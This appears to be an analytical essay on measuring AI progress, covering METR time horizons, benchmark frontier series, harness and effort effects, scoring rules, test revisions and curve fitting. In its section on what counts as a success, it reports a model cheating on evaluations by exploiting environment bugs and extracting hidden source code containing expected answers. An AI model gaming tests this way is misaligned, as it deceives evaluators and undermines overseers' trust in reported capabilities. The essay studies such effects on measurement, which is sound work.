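Lewis cautions that the dividing line at 2024 is arbitrary and that he had to look up some of the release dates. He also notes that most of the scores come from recent models, which are near the ceiling of the old tests, so the fit may underestimate how steep those tests are. The tests could also have become steeper while the index corrected for it properly. His analysis therefore offers an alternative explanation for the speed-up but doesn't show that it is the right one.

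The same suspicion applies to the time horizon, because METR's set of tasks also joins easy and hard collections. The shortest quarter or so are mostly single software actions that take seconds, while most of the rest are longer jobs that chain many such actions together. The longer jobs should separate models of different ability more sharply. If a model's success rate on single actions rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on ten in a row rises from 35% to 60%. In log-odds, the gain is 0.75 on the single action and 1.02 on the chain of ten. Steady improvement would therefore look faster when the frontier moves from the short tasks to the long ones. Lewis observes that METR's trend steepens near this transition.

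This explanation fits an odd result from METR. Claude Opus 4.6 failed some of the short tasks, yet changing the data so that it passes all of them lowers its estimated 50% horizon by about 25%. A single curve is fitted to short and long tasks together, and failures on short tasks make it shallower. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, so it drops below 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon rises, as expected for a model that makes fewer mistakes. An analyst who compares models by their 50% horizons should therefore check whether a gain comes from results on the long tasks or from a change in the shape of the curve.

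### Is exponential growth in the scores or in the clock?

METR's chart shows the horizon growing exponentially. Lewis found that plotting the percentage of tasks completed on a linear scale gives nearly the same picture. The horizon doubles with about every 6 additional percentage points, so a steady rise in the score appears as exponential growth in the horizon.

This follows from how the tasks are distributed. If they are spread evenly over the logarithm of their length, with 6% of them in each doubling, the set covers about 17 doublings, for example from one second to 29 hours. A model whose horizon doubles then completes another 6% or so of the tasks. The relation bends slightly at around 25%, which Lewis attributes to a shortage of short tasks.

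A doubling of human time means the same thing whatever the mix of tasks, while the steps in the raw score depend on which tasks METR included, so there is no reason to prefer the raw score as a unit. But twice the time may not mean twice the capability. Lewis draws on research on people, whose completion times typically follow a lognormal distribution. In a common model, the time grows exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability. On tasks taken from maintaining METR's code, METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it timed, but few would conclude that they were ten times as capable. If human time works this way, exponential growth in horizons is compatible with roughly linear growth in ability.

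Measuring progress in minutes leads to strange results. METR's horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. By this measure, the 426-minute gain from one version update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. On the 80% horizon, the update's gain would still equal 40% of all earlier progress. Any exponential series has this problem, because the gain over slightly more than one doubling time exceeds the entire previous total.

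Lewis admits that his intuition could be wrong, because people may perceive differences in capability logarithmically, as they do brightness and loudness. Minutes could also be the natural unit for someone who pays for work by the hour. Anyone who uses horizons to argue that AI capability itself grows exponentially needs to justify measuring capability in minutes, and the straight line on METR's chart is not a justification.

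### Longer and less tidy tasks

Estimates of the horizon also become less precise as models get better. A set of tasks can bracket a model's ability only if it includes tasks the model usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours around its 12-hour horizon. The interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Given that interval, the rate in the last row of the table above could be anywhere from 1.5 to 9 doublings a year.

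Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed too few people and drew them largely from its own circle. He also quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real work: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes. An unrepresentative group of people would shift all horizons by a similar factor and leave the doubling time about the same. Overly tidy tasks could bias the doubling time more, because models may improve faster on them than on messier work.

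Naam claims in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is happening. He compares METR's trend with data from real work at AI companies and finds that the 80%-success horizon on OpenAI's research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the trend predicted. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

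In a rough calculation from those four numbers, the growth of the horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a logistic curve through each month's pair gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to the trend on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from 13 to 16 minutes, because the October curve is shallower. The 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, so they are only an indication. On this evidence, Naam's criticism is strong for the level of the horizon and for reliable performance, but weaker for the pace of growth at 50%.

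METR addressed both the shortage of hard tasks and their tidiness in its update of 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on capabilities that could speed up AI research. Besides the time horizon, it describes a separate modelling method called MCI. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker where tasks required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical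 arguments.

Those results have no obvious place on a scale of task length. When a model produces no useful design, the number of hours a person would need doesn't describe what the model lacked. The new long tasks fit the scale better, although estimating their lengths loses some of the advantage of timing people. Lewis expected that extending the scale upwards would be difficult even with timed tasks, because different people would be timed on the new ones. If they worked twice as fast as the people timed on the old tasks, the new tasks would look half as long. Moving a model from the old tasks to the new ones would then halve its measured horizon, a loss of about four months of progress on the trend.

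## Which scores enter the record: models, settings and revised tests

A new set of tasks can change a model's measured horizon even if the model stays the same. The choice of models, how testers run them and what counts as a success can also change the results. Analysts make these decisions before they pick a unit or fit a curve, and the decisions can affect the results more than the unit or curve does.

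Many older tests have too few recorded results to show how the rate of progress changed. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 language and computer-vision benchmarks from Papers With Code, then the largest archive of AI results. Of the 1,318 language benchmarks with any result, only 661 (50%) had results at three or more dates. Two dates give an average rate, but detecting a change in the rate requires at least three. To compare the shapes of curves, Ott and colleagues required at least five records over at least a year, which left 654 benchmarks. Researchers had kept working on those tests, so their curves may not be typical.

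### Four ways to build a frontier series

For Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the researchers prepared each set of scores in four ways:

- Records at release: one point for each model that beat all earlier ones, placed at its release date.
- Named releases: one point for each main numbered model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants.
- Daily maximum: the best score so far on every day, which stays flat between records.
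- Daily interpolation: a value for every day, on a straight line from each record to the next.

On GPQA Diamond, the record rose from 62% to 77% when OpenAI released o1. Halfway between the dates of those two records, the daily maximum is still 62%, while the interpolated value is 69.5%. Keeping only named releases would exclude Grok 4's 87%, because its developer, xAI, is not one of the three companies. The best remaining score in July 2025 would be about 85%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

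The daily maximum can make more frequent releases look like faster progress. Suppose the score of the best model inside the AI companies starts at 20% and rises by two percentage points a month. The companies release a model at the start, another after 12 months, and then one every three months.

| Series | Average in year 1 | Average in year 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily maximum | 20% | 53% | 33 points |
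| Daily interpolation | 32% | 56% | 24 points |

The true pace is 24 points a year. The daily maximum overstates it because the best public model was on average six months out of date in the first year and only six weeks in the second. Interpolation removes this effect, but it fills the gaps with scores that no public model had and that nobody can calculate until the next record.

In this example, the records at release all lie on the true line, so a line fitted to them has the right slope. But five of the six points fall in the last 12 months, so if the pace had differed between the two years, an ordinary fit would mostly reflect the second year. Epoch AI therefore also measured its curves' errors day by day, so that periods with many points did not count for more. Its broad conclusions held for all four series.

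### Why the best of many scores is too high

A frontier series selects the highest scores, some of which are high by luck, so it can rise even when models don't improve. Suppose two models appear in one year and ten more in the next, all with a true score of 80%. If each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected record rises from 81.7% after the first year to 84.9% after the second.

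In practice, the bias from reporting the best score is usually smaller than the published standard errors imply, because much of that error comes from the choice of questions, and an easy set of questions raises every model's score. Scores still vary by chance from run to run. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and randomness settings with OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. The best run would score roughly three points above the middle of that range.

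The Epoch Capabilities Index makes a similar selection, taking each model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort and the company hosting the model. This captures the upper end of what the model can do, but a model with results at six settings has six chances of a lucky score. Epoch AI limits the problem by combining only results for models with the same name and release day.

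Noise is especially large where a test has few hard tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20. A record that is too high stays in the series until another model beats it, so progress first looks too fast and then too slow. A simple remedy is to rerun each record-setting model and enter the second score, which wasn't selected for being high.

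### Harness, effort, attempts and cost

On some tests, changing only the harness can shift a score by more than a year's worth of progress. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

The standard harness gives models from all companies the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider-adapted harness uses features that OpenAI built for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, a step called compaction. ARC Prize tested six levels of reasoning effort, with these scores and total costs (to the nearest $100):

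| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapted | Cost, standard | Cost, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The headline gap of 37 points between the standard and adapted harnesses compares one at maximum effort with the other at high effort. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 points at the maximum setting to 80 at the low setting. Changing the effort setting moved the score by up to 45 points on the standard harness but by only three on the adapted one.

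Cost limits can also affect which scores count. A cap of $20,000 per run would exclude every result on the standard harness but admit four of the six on the adapted one. On both harnesses, the run at maximum reasoning effort cost the least.

OpenAI had already examined the standard harness after GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored only 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra show an effect in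 the same direction.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread through the press, including TNW's own coverage. The comparison shows a gain of 92 points, but the two scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the gain is 55 points. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 38.3% would not be clean either, because the 38.3% comes from the public games.

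That article's headline is overstated, though. Sol had the same two features and still fell far short of Astra, so the model also mattered. A harness built around a particular test can raise a model's score by more than those features raised Sol's. TNW reports that one from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

An analyst can build a frontier series from results on either of ARC Prize's harnesses. The standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, and the adapted one is better for showing what a model can do with its developer's own tools. Switching harnesses partway through the series would add a 37-point jump in a single day. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* labels each result with its harness, so an analyst can use only one.

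Other tests show smaller effects of the same kind. Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test with simulated users.

Outside companies that host open models also introduce errors, such as cut-off answers. Epoch found that these companies served a newer model noticeably worse than established ones. If testers run models soon after release and never repeat the runs, the latest scores will tend to be too low and recent progress will look too slow.

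The number of attempts needs the same care. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are correct, RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* gives the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two correct answers in ten attempts, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in each of two runs, but 17% if success in either run counts. METR's horizons are based on average success instead: METR (2026) typically gives a model eight attempts at each task and scores every one as a pass or a fail.

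Settings may matter less as models get better at a test. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, using 24 versions that varied features such as wording or randomness settings. The average score explained 92.4% of the variation in how often a model gave the same answer in all 24. Some of that link is automatic, because a model that is nearly always right must nearly always give the same answer, but consistency was well above what chance would produce. The study covered only open models and minor prompt changes. If the pattern holds more widely, scores near the start of a rise are more sensitive to settings than scores near the end, so the start date is less certain than the end date.

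### What counts as a success

The scoring rule can determine the result even when the harness is fixed. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

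The next table gives METR's estimates under three rules. The last column is a rough calculation of the doubling time since August 2025, when GPT-5 had a horizon of about three hours.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Doubling time since GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 5.5 months |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 2.3 months |
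| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Under 1.6 months |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the first rule, but far ahead of both under the last.

Counting cheating as failure can underestimate ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust. It also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so part of the difference between Sol and other models could come from the test itself.

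The usual rule is still the best choice for a long series because METR applied it to earlier models. But if newer models cheat more on tasks they could have solved, the rule will make progress look slower than it is.

Technical failures raise a similar issue. When Epoch ran Grok 4 on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, network errors or timeouts affected eight of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that the scoring rule generally counted such problems as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had also solved all eight affected problems, it would have scored 19%.

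### Bridging a revised test

METR's move to its larger task set in January 2026 shows how large a break a revised test can cause in a series. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Two of the models it re-scored moved in opposite directions:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |

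From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled 4.0 times on the old tasks and 5.9 times on the new ones. Combining GPT-4's old score with GPT-5's new score gives 4.7 doublings, which matches neither set.

Linking scores from before and after a test revision requires re-scoring models across the range of ability, because the revision can change different models' horizons by different factors. An analyst who had only GPT-5's old and new scores might multiply all old horizons by 1.55. That would raise GPT-4's horizon to 13 minutes, but its measured horizon on the new tasks is 3.6 minutes.

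The doubling time since 2023 is 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. That is roughly 20% shorter, which means 26% more doublings per year, although METR describes it as 20% faster progress. The two trends also use slightly different sets of models.

METR had changed its testing software at the same time, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both versions. Only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. On the new tasks, three models had almost the same horizons with either version. METR therefore attributes most of the shift to random variation between runs and to the new tasks, which probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

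METR had no new scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it added their old time horizons to the new series. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days both before and after the revision, but this is weak evidence that the revision made no difference, because the earliest points are the same in both series.

If testers cannot run old models again, they can adjust the old scores. For its index, Epoch AI divides scores on the first version of FrontierMath by the share of problems without errors. Because 43% of the problems in the first three tiers had errors, Gemini 3 Pro's score rises from 38% to 67%. This adjustment is valid only if no model could score on the faulty problems. When a model has scores on both versions, Epoch uses only the score from the new version.

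Breaks can also occur without a new edition of the test. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its token limit for FrontierMath tenfold and re-ran some recent, high-performing models. An analyst who compares their new scores with those of older models run under the old limit will count the effect of the larger limit as progress.

Two months later, Epoch corrected one faulty problem in the fourth tier and reran it only on models that had scored above 10%, so weaker models could not gain the extra two points. Limiting the rerun saves money and hardly affects the frontier, but it slightly widens the gap between the leaders and the rest.

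### Developers' scores, leaked questions and dates

Developers usually publish the first scores for their models, and on GPQA Diamond these have mostly been close to independent scores. Epoch AI compared its own scores for eight models with published ones and found no significant differences. Seven of the published scores came from the developers and one from an outside tester. Six of the seven developer-reported scores were higher than Epoch's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. With standard errors of two to three points, the comparison could easily miss a bias of that size. It also includes only one model per developer, which leaves out the ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

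Other tests leave developers more freedom. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI's FrontierMath scores may differ from Epoch's because OpenAI used a stronger harness, more computation or a different subset of problems. Published figures can also change. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found five changed results. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Analysts should therefore record the date and settings with every score.

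Independent testers sometimes have ties to the developer. xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4, though Epoch kept editorial control. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post on Sol, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Test questions can also leak into training data, so that a model recalls answers instead of working them out. Leakage tends to grow as people publish and discuss solutions, so it can raise the measured rate of progress as well as individual scores. To limit leakage, Epoch AI blocks automated programs from reading its logs of models' answers.

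Evaluators can test for leakage by withholding some questions from a model's developer. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the fourth tier of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved five of the withheld problems (25%) and three of those OpenAI could see (11%). Leakage should produce a higher score on the problems OpenAI could see, although eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small effect.

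Training dates can also help rule out memorisation. Epoch AI notes that nobody had published a solution to any of the 68 mathematics problems in a newer test as of August 2026, so a model whose training data end before then cannot have memorised one. Gains on the test will become harder to interpret with later models, which may have seen published solutions.

Each score also needs a date, and the model's release date is usually better than the test date. METR sometimes tests a model long after its release. Suppose two models come out six months apart and the second has twice the horizon of the first. If METR tests the first on its release date and the second three months after its release, the doubling time is six months by release date and nine by test date.

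Dating scores by model release causes a different error when testers run an old model with a newer harness. Recording Sol's 38.3% under the model's launch date would backdate an improvement that OpenAI published at the end of July 2026. An analyst can avoid this by treating the model and the new harness as a separate system, dated from when both were available.

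## Fitting a curve and stating its uncertainty

A line between two scores ignores everything in between. A curve fitted to the whole frontier series uses more of the record, and an analyst can read the rate from its parameters. For a test with a floor and a ceiling, the usual choice is the S-shaped logistic curve:

F(t) = g + (c − g) / [1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))]

Here g is the chance floor, c is the ceiling, t₀ is the date on which the frontier is halfway between them, and k is the yearly growth in the log-odds of the chance-corrected score. The curve gives three quantities:

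- the midpoint date, t₀;
- the steepest slope, k(c − g)/4, which the curve reaches at the midpoint;
- the rise time from 10% to 90% of the range, 4.39/k.

GPQA Diamond's half-yearly frontier scores from July 2023 to July 2025 (35%, 42%, 54%, 77% and 87%) provide a small example. If the floor is 25% and the analyst fixes the ceiling in advance, converting the scores to chance-corrected log-odds turns the curve into a straight line with slope k. The table shows the results for three ceilings and the scores each curve predicts for later dates.

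| Assumed ceiling | Midpoint | Steepest slope (points a year) | Rise time (years) | Predicted for end of 2025 | Predicted for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | June 2024 | 36 | 2.0 | 90% | 91% |
| 97% | Early August 2024 | 34 | 2.3 | 92% | 96% |
| 100% | Late August 2024 | 33 | 2.5 | 94% | 98% |

The best score for 2025 was 93%, and OpenAI reported 96% for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The curve with a 97% ceiling comes closest to both. In July 2025, though, the original five scores were not enough to determine the ceiling, because all three curves miss them by two to three points on average.

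### Other shapes

The logistic curve is symmetric, so the climb from 10% to 50% of the range takes as long as the climb from 50% to 90%. The Gompertz curve rises early and flattens slowly:

F(t) = g + (c − g) × exp(−e^(−k(t − t₀)))

A Gompertz curve is steepest at 37% of the range, where its slope is k(c − g)/e, or about 0.37k(c − g). Its rise time is 3.08/k, and the upper half of that rise takes 1.6 times as long as the lower half. This shape suits a test with a few very hard questions that models still get wrong long after they have learned to answer the rest. The two curves can be compared by their rise times but not by their values of k. On the GPQA Diamond scores, with a ceiling of 100%, a Gompertz curve also gives a rise time of 2.5 years.

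A straight line has only a starting level and a slope. It fits well in the middle of a rise but eventually predicts scores above 100%.

### The 2026 fits to five tests

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted all three shapes to the frontier series of five tests. The scores came from technical reports, model cards and outside evaluations of 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. He chose among the curves with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which weighs how closely a curve fits against how many parameters it uses. For least-squares fits, the usual form is

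AIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2p

where n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and p is the number of fitted parameters. The curve with the lowest value wins. A line has two parameters, and Krakauer's logistic and Gompertz curves have four, so they start with a handicap of 4. Only differences in AIC matter, so the three middle columns show how far each curve's AIC lies above that of the best one.

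| Test | Data points | Logistic | Gompertz | Line | Chosen curve and its ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad multiple-choice exam) | 7 | Best | 0.2 | 1.1 | Logistic, 94% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 0.8 | 1.5 | Best | Line |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | 7.5 | 8.8 | Best | Line |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | 1.1 | Best | 2.3 | Gompertz, 104% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | Best | 0.1 | 12.9 | Logistic, 92% |

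A curve whose AIC is higher by Δ has e^(−Δ/2) times the support of the best one. On GPQA Diamond, the Gompertz curve has 95% of the logistic curve's support and a straight line has less than 0.2%, so the scores clearly bend, but they do not show whether the curve is symmetric, like the logistic, or lopsided, like the Gompertz. On MMLU, a straight line has 58% of the best curve's support, so the 94% ceiling depends on a choice of curve that the data barely favour.

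Two of the results look odd. HumanEval's fitted ceiling is 104%, which is impossible for a percentage score. Krakauer takes this as a sign that the test has not yet saturated. On MATH, the logistic curve's AIC is 7.5 higher than the line's. A logistic curve with a very wide range can approximate a line arbitrarily closely, so its AIC should never be higher by more than 4, the penalty for its extra parameters. The fitting procedure must have limited the curve's parameters or missed its best fit.

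A bigger problem is that the logistic curve has four parameters, which is a lot for seven or eight points. The small-sample version of AIC adds 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1), where n is the number of points and K is the number of fitted parameters plus one for the noise. With eight points, this adds 30 to the logistic curve's AIC and 6 to the line's. On GPQA Diamond, the line's AIC goes from 12.9 above the logistic curve's to 11.1 below it, so the line becomes the preferred fit. With MMLU's seven points, the correction for the logistic curve is 60.

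The remedy is to fix the floor at its known value, which for GPQA Diamond is 25% by design. If a logistic curve with that floor fits about as well as Krakauer's, it beats the line again, by about 8. Krakauer calls conclusions from so few data provisional.

Astra's score of 96% contradicts the fitted ceiling of 92%. The 93% for 2025 was compatible with it, since a fitted curve can miss a score by a point. If the true ceiling were 92%, about 16 of the 198 answer keys would be wrong. A score of 96% means only eight answers were marked wrong, so Astra would have had to match at least half of the faulty keys. OpenAI's own figure may be somewhat high, and its standard error is 1.4 points, but the simplest explanation is that the fitted ceiling reflected a slower stretch in 2025 rather than the limit of the test. A study that ended the measurement period at nine tenths of the fitted range would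 have stopped at 85%, when models still had at least 11 points to gain.

### Why the lower half of a curve does not show the ceiling

The estimate is much worse if the scores have not yet reached the midpoint. Far below it, a logistic curve with a floor of zero is almost an exponential:

F(t) ≈ c × e^(−kt₀) × e^(kt)

The ceiling and the midpoint date appear only in the product c × e^(−kt₀). Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by 0.69/k years leaves the product unchanged, so the early scores cannot separate the two. Closer to the midpoint, a slightly different k makes up for most of the remaining difference. These two hypothetical curves have ceilings of 50% and 100%:

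| Year | Ceiling 50%, k = 1.5, midpoint at year 3 | Ceiling 100%, k = 1.28, midpoint at year 3.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.2% |
| 4 | 40.9% | 54.8% |
| 5 | 47.6% | 81.3% |

Up to year 3, the two curves differ by at most about half a point. The standard error of a 25% score on a 100-question test is over four points, so no fit to scores from those years could distinguish the curves. Yet their steepest slopes are 19 and 32 points a year.

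FrontierMath was in this position in 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, put the best score at about 10% at the start of the year and about 25% in October. A logistic curve through those two points has a steepest slope of 37 points a year if the ceiling is 100%, and 25 points a year if it is 58%, the lowest ceiling suggested by the later audit of the test's problems. The rise times are closer, at 3.0 and 2.6 years, so the rise time is the safer figure to report for a test still in its lower half. Near the top, the steepest slope is safer. Changing GPQA Diamond's ceiling from 92% to 100% lengthened the rise time by a quarter but changed the steepest slope by less than a tenth.

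### From sources of error to an interval

A rate should be stated with an uncertainty interval. Curve-fitting software usually reports one, but that interval normally covers only the scatter of the points around the curve. For GPQA Diamond with a 97% ceiling, the 95% confidence interval for the rise time calculated this way is 1.9 to 3.0 years. The interval should account for at least four sources of error.

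The number of questions limits the precision of every score. Claude 2's 35% and Grok 4's 87% have standard errors of 3.4 and 2.4 points, so the gain of 26 points a year between them has a 95% interval of about 22 to 30. This interval is slightly too wide, because both models answered the same questions.

Few models set records, so a single release can move the fit. Refitting the curve with one point left out at a time shows by how much. With a ceiling of 100%, GPQA Diamond's rise time stays between 2.3 and 2.5 years whichever of the five half-yearly scores is dropped. No single score changes the estimate much, but this check can't detect an error that all five share.

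Models are also not independent, as Krakauer points out, because developers design each one to improve on earlier ones and train them on overlapping text. When one model lies above the trend, the next often does too, so ten releases carry less information than ten independent measurements. If errors in neighbouring points have a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error of a slope in a long series is about 1.7 times the reported one. In the example above, this would widen the interval for the rise time to roughly 1.7 to 3.9 years. Filling in a value for every day makes the problem worse, because software then treats a handful of records as hundreds of observations.

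The last source of uncertainty is the choice of curve and its ceiling. In Krakauer's results, some curve shapes fit almost equally well, so reporting only the best-fitting one understates the uncertainty.

Resampling can combine all four. One round works like this:

1. Draw as many questions as the test has, at random and with repeats allowed, and rescore every model on them.
2. Draw whole developers or blocks of time in the same way, instead of single models, so that related releases stay together.
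3. Rebuild the frontier series from the models drawn.
4. Pick a ceiling from the range that audits of the answer keys allow.
5. Pick one of the plausible curves, fit it and record the rise time.

After a thousand rounds, the interval is the range covering the middle 95% of the recorded rise times. Step 1 requires each model's answers to each question. If only total scores are available, the analyst can instead add a random error of the right size to each score, but this ignores the overlap in questions.

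### Testing whether the rate has changed

A logistic curve speeds up until its midpoint and slows down afterwards, even if ability rises steadily. Percentage scores on one test are therefore a poor measure of acceleration. Analysts look for acceleration on scales without a ceiling, mainly the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, by comparing the slopes before and after a certain date.

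*METR time horizons now 10x year* calculates that the horizon has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. On a logarithmic scale, the pace rose about twofold, from 1.6 to 3.3 doublings a year, although the yearly growth factor more than tripled.

Estimated dates of acceleration need as much care. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places a 90% acceleration of the ECI in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration of the time horizon in October 2024. It links both to reasoning models, but the first reasoning model came out in September 2024, five months after the ECI's break. A search for the best-fitting breakpoint will also find one in noisy data from a steady trend. An analyst can check how large such spurious breaks can be by simulating steady progress with the same noise many times and running the same search on each simulation.

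Rates measured over short periods are also unreliable. *Over eight months of progress in two* converts the gap in index points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, announced two months later, into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, from 12 hours to 87. Epoch's interval for Claude Fable 5 implies a standard error of about two index points for a single model. The gap between two such models has a standard error of 2.8 points, and multiplying a two-month gap by six to get a yearly rate raises the standard error to 17 points, which is more than the ECI's trend of 14 points a year.

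### Epoch's test of April 2026

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a more demanding test, comparing curves by how well they predicted scores they had not been fitted to. The GPQA Diamond series shows how this works. A line fitted to the first three half-yearly scores predicts 63% for January 2025, and a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling predicts 67%. The actual score was 77%. When refitted with the fourth score included, both predict the fifth to within one point. Over the two rounds, the logistic curve was more accurate, with a root-mean-square error of 7 points against 10 for the line, although neither predicted o1's jump.

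Epoch did this with eight curves, in which y is the measure of capability and t is the time in years:

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Constant for each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with one break | Constant, or changes once |
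| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises steadily |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch fitted the curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. The first training period ended between January 2024 and January 2025, depending on the measure. Epoch used each fitted curve to predict all later observations, then added the next observation to the training data and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their error over the next six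 months, which kept it from picking whichever forecasting distance gave the neatest answer.

To check how robust the ranking was, Epoch removed single observations or blocks covering a tenth of the data. It included a curve among the best performers if that curve did better than the top-ranked one overall in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

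On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. On WeirdML, a single line for all models predicted best, and scores showed no sign of acceleration.

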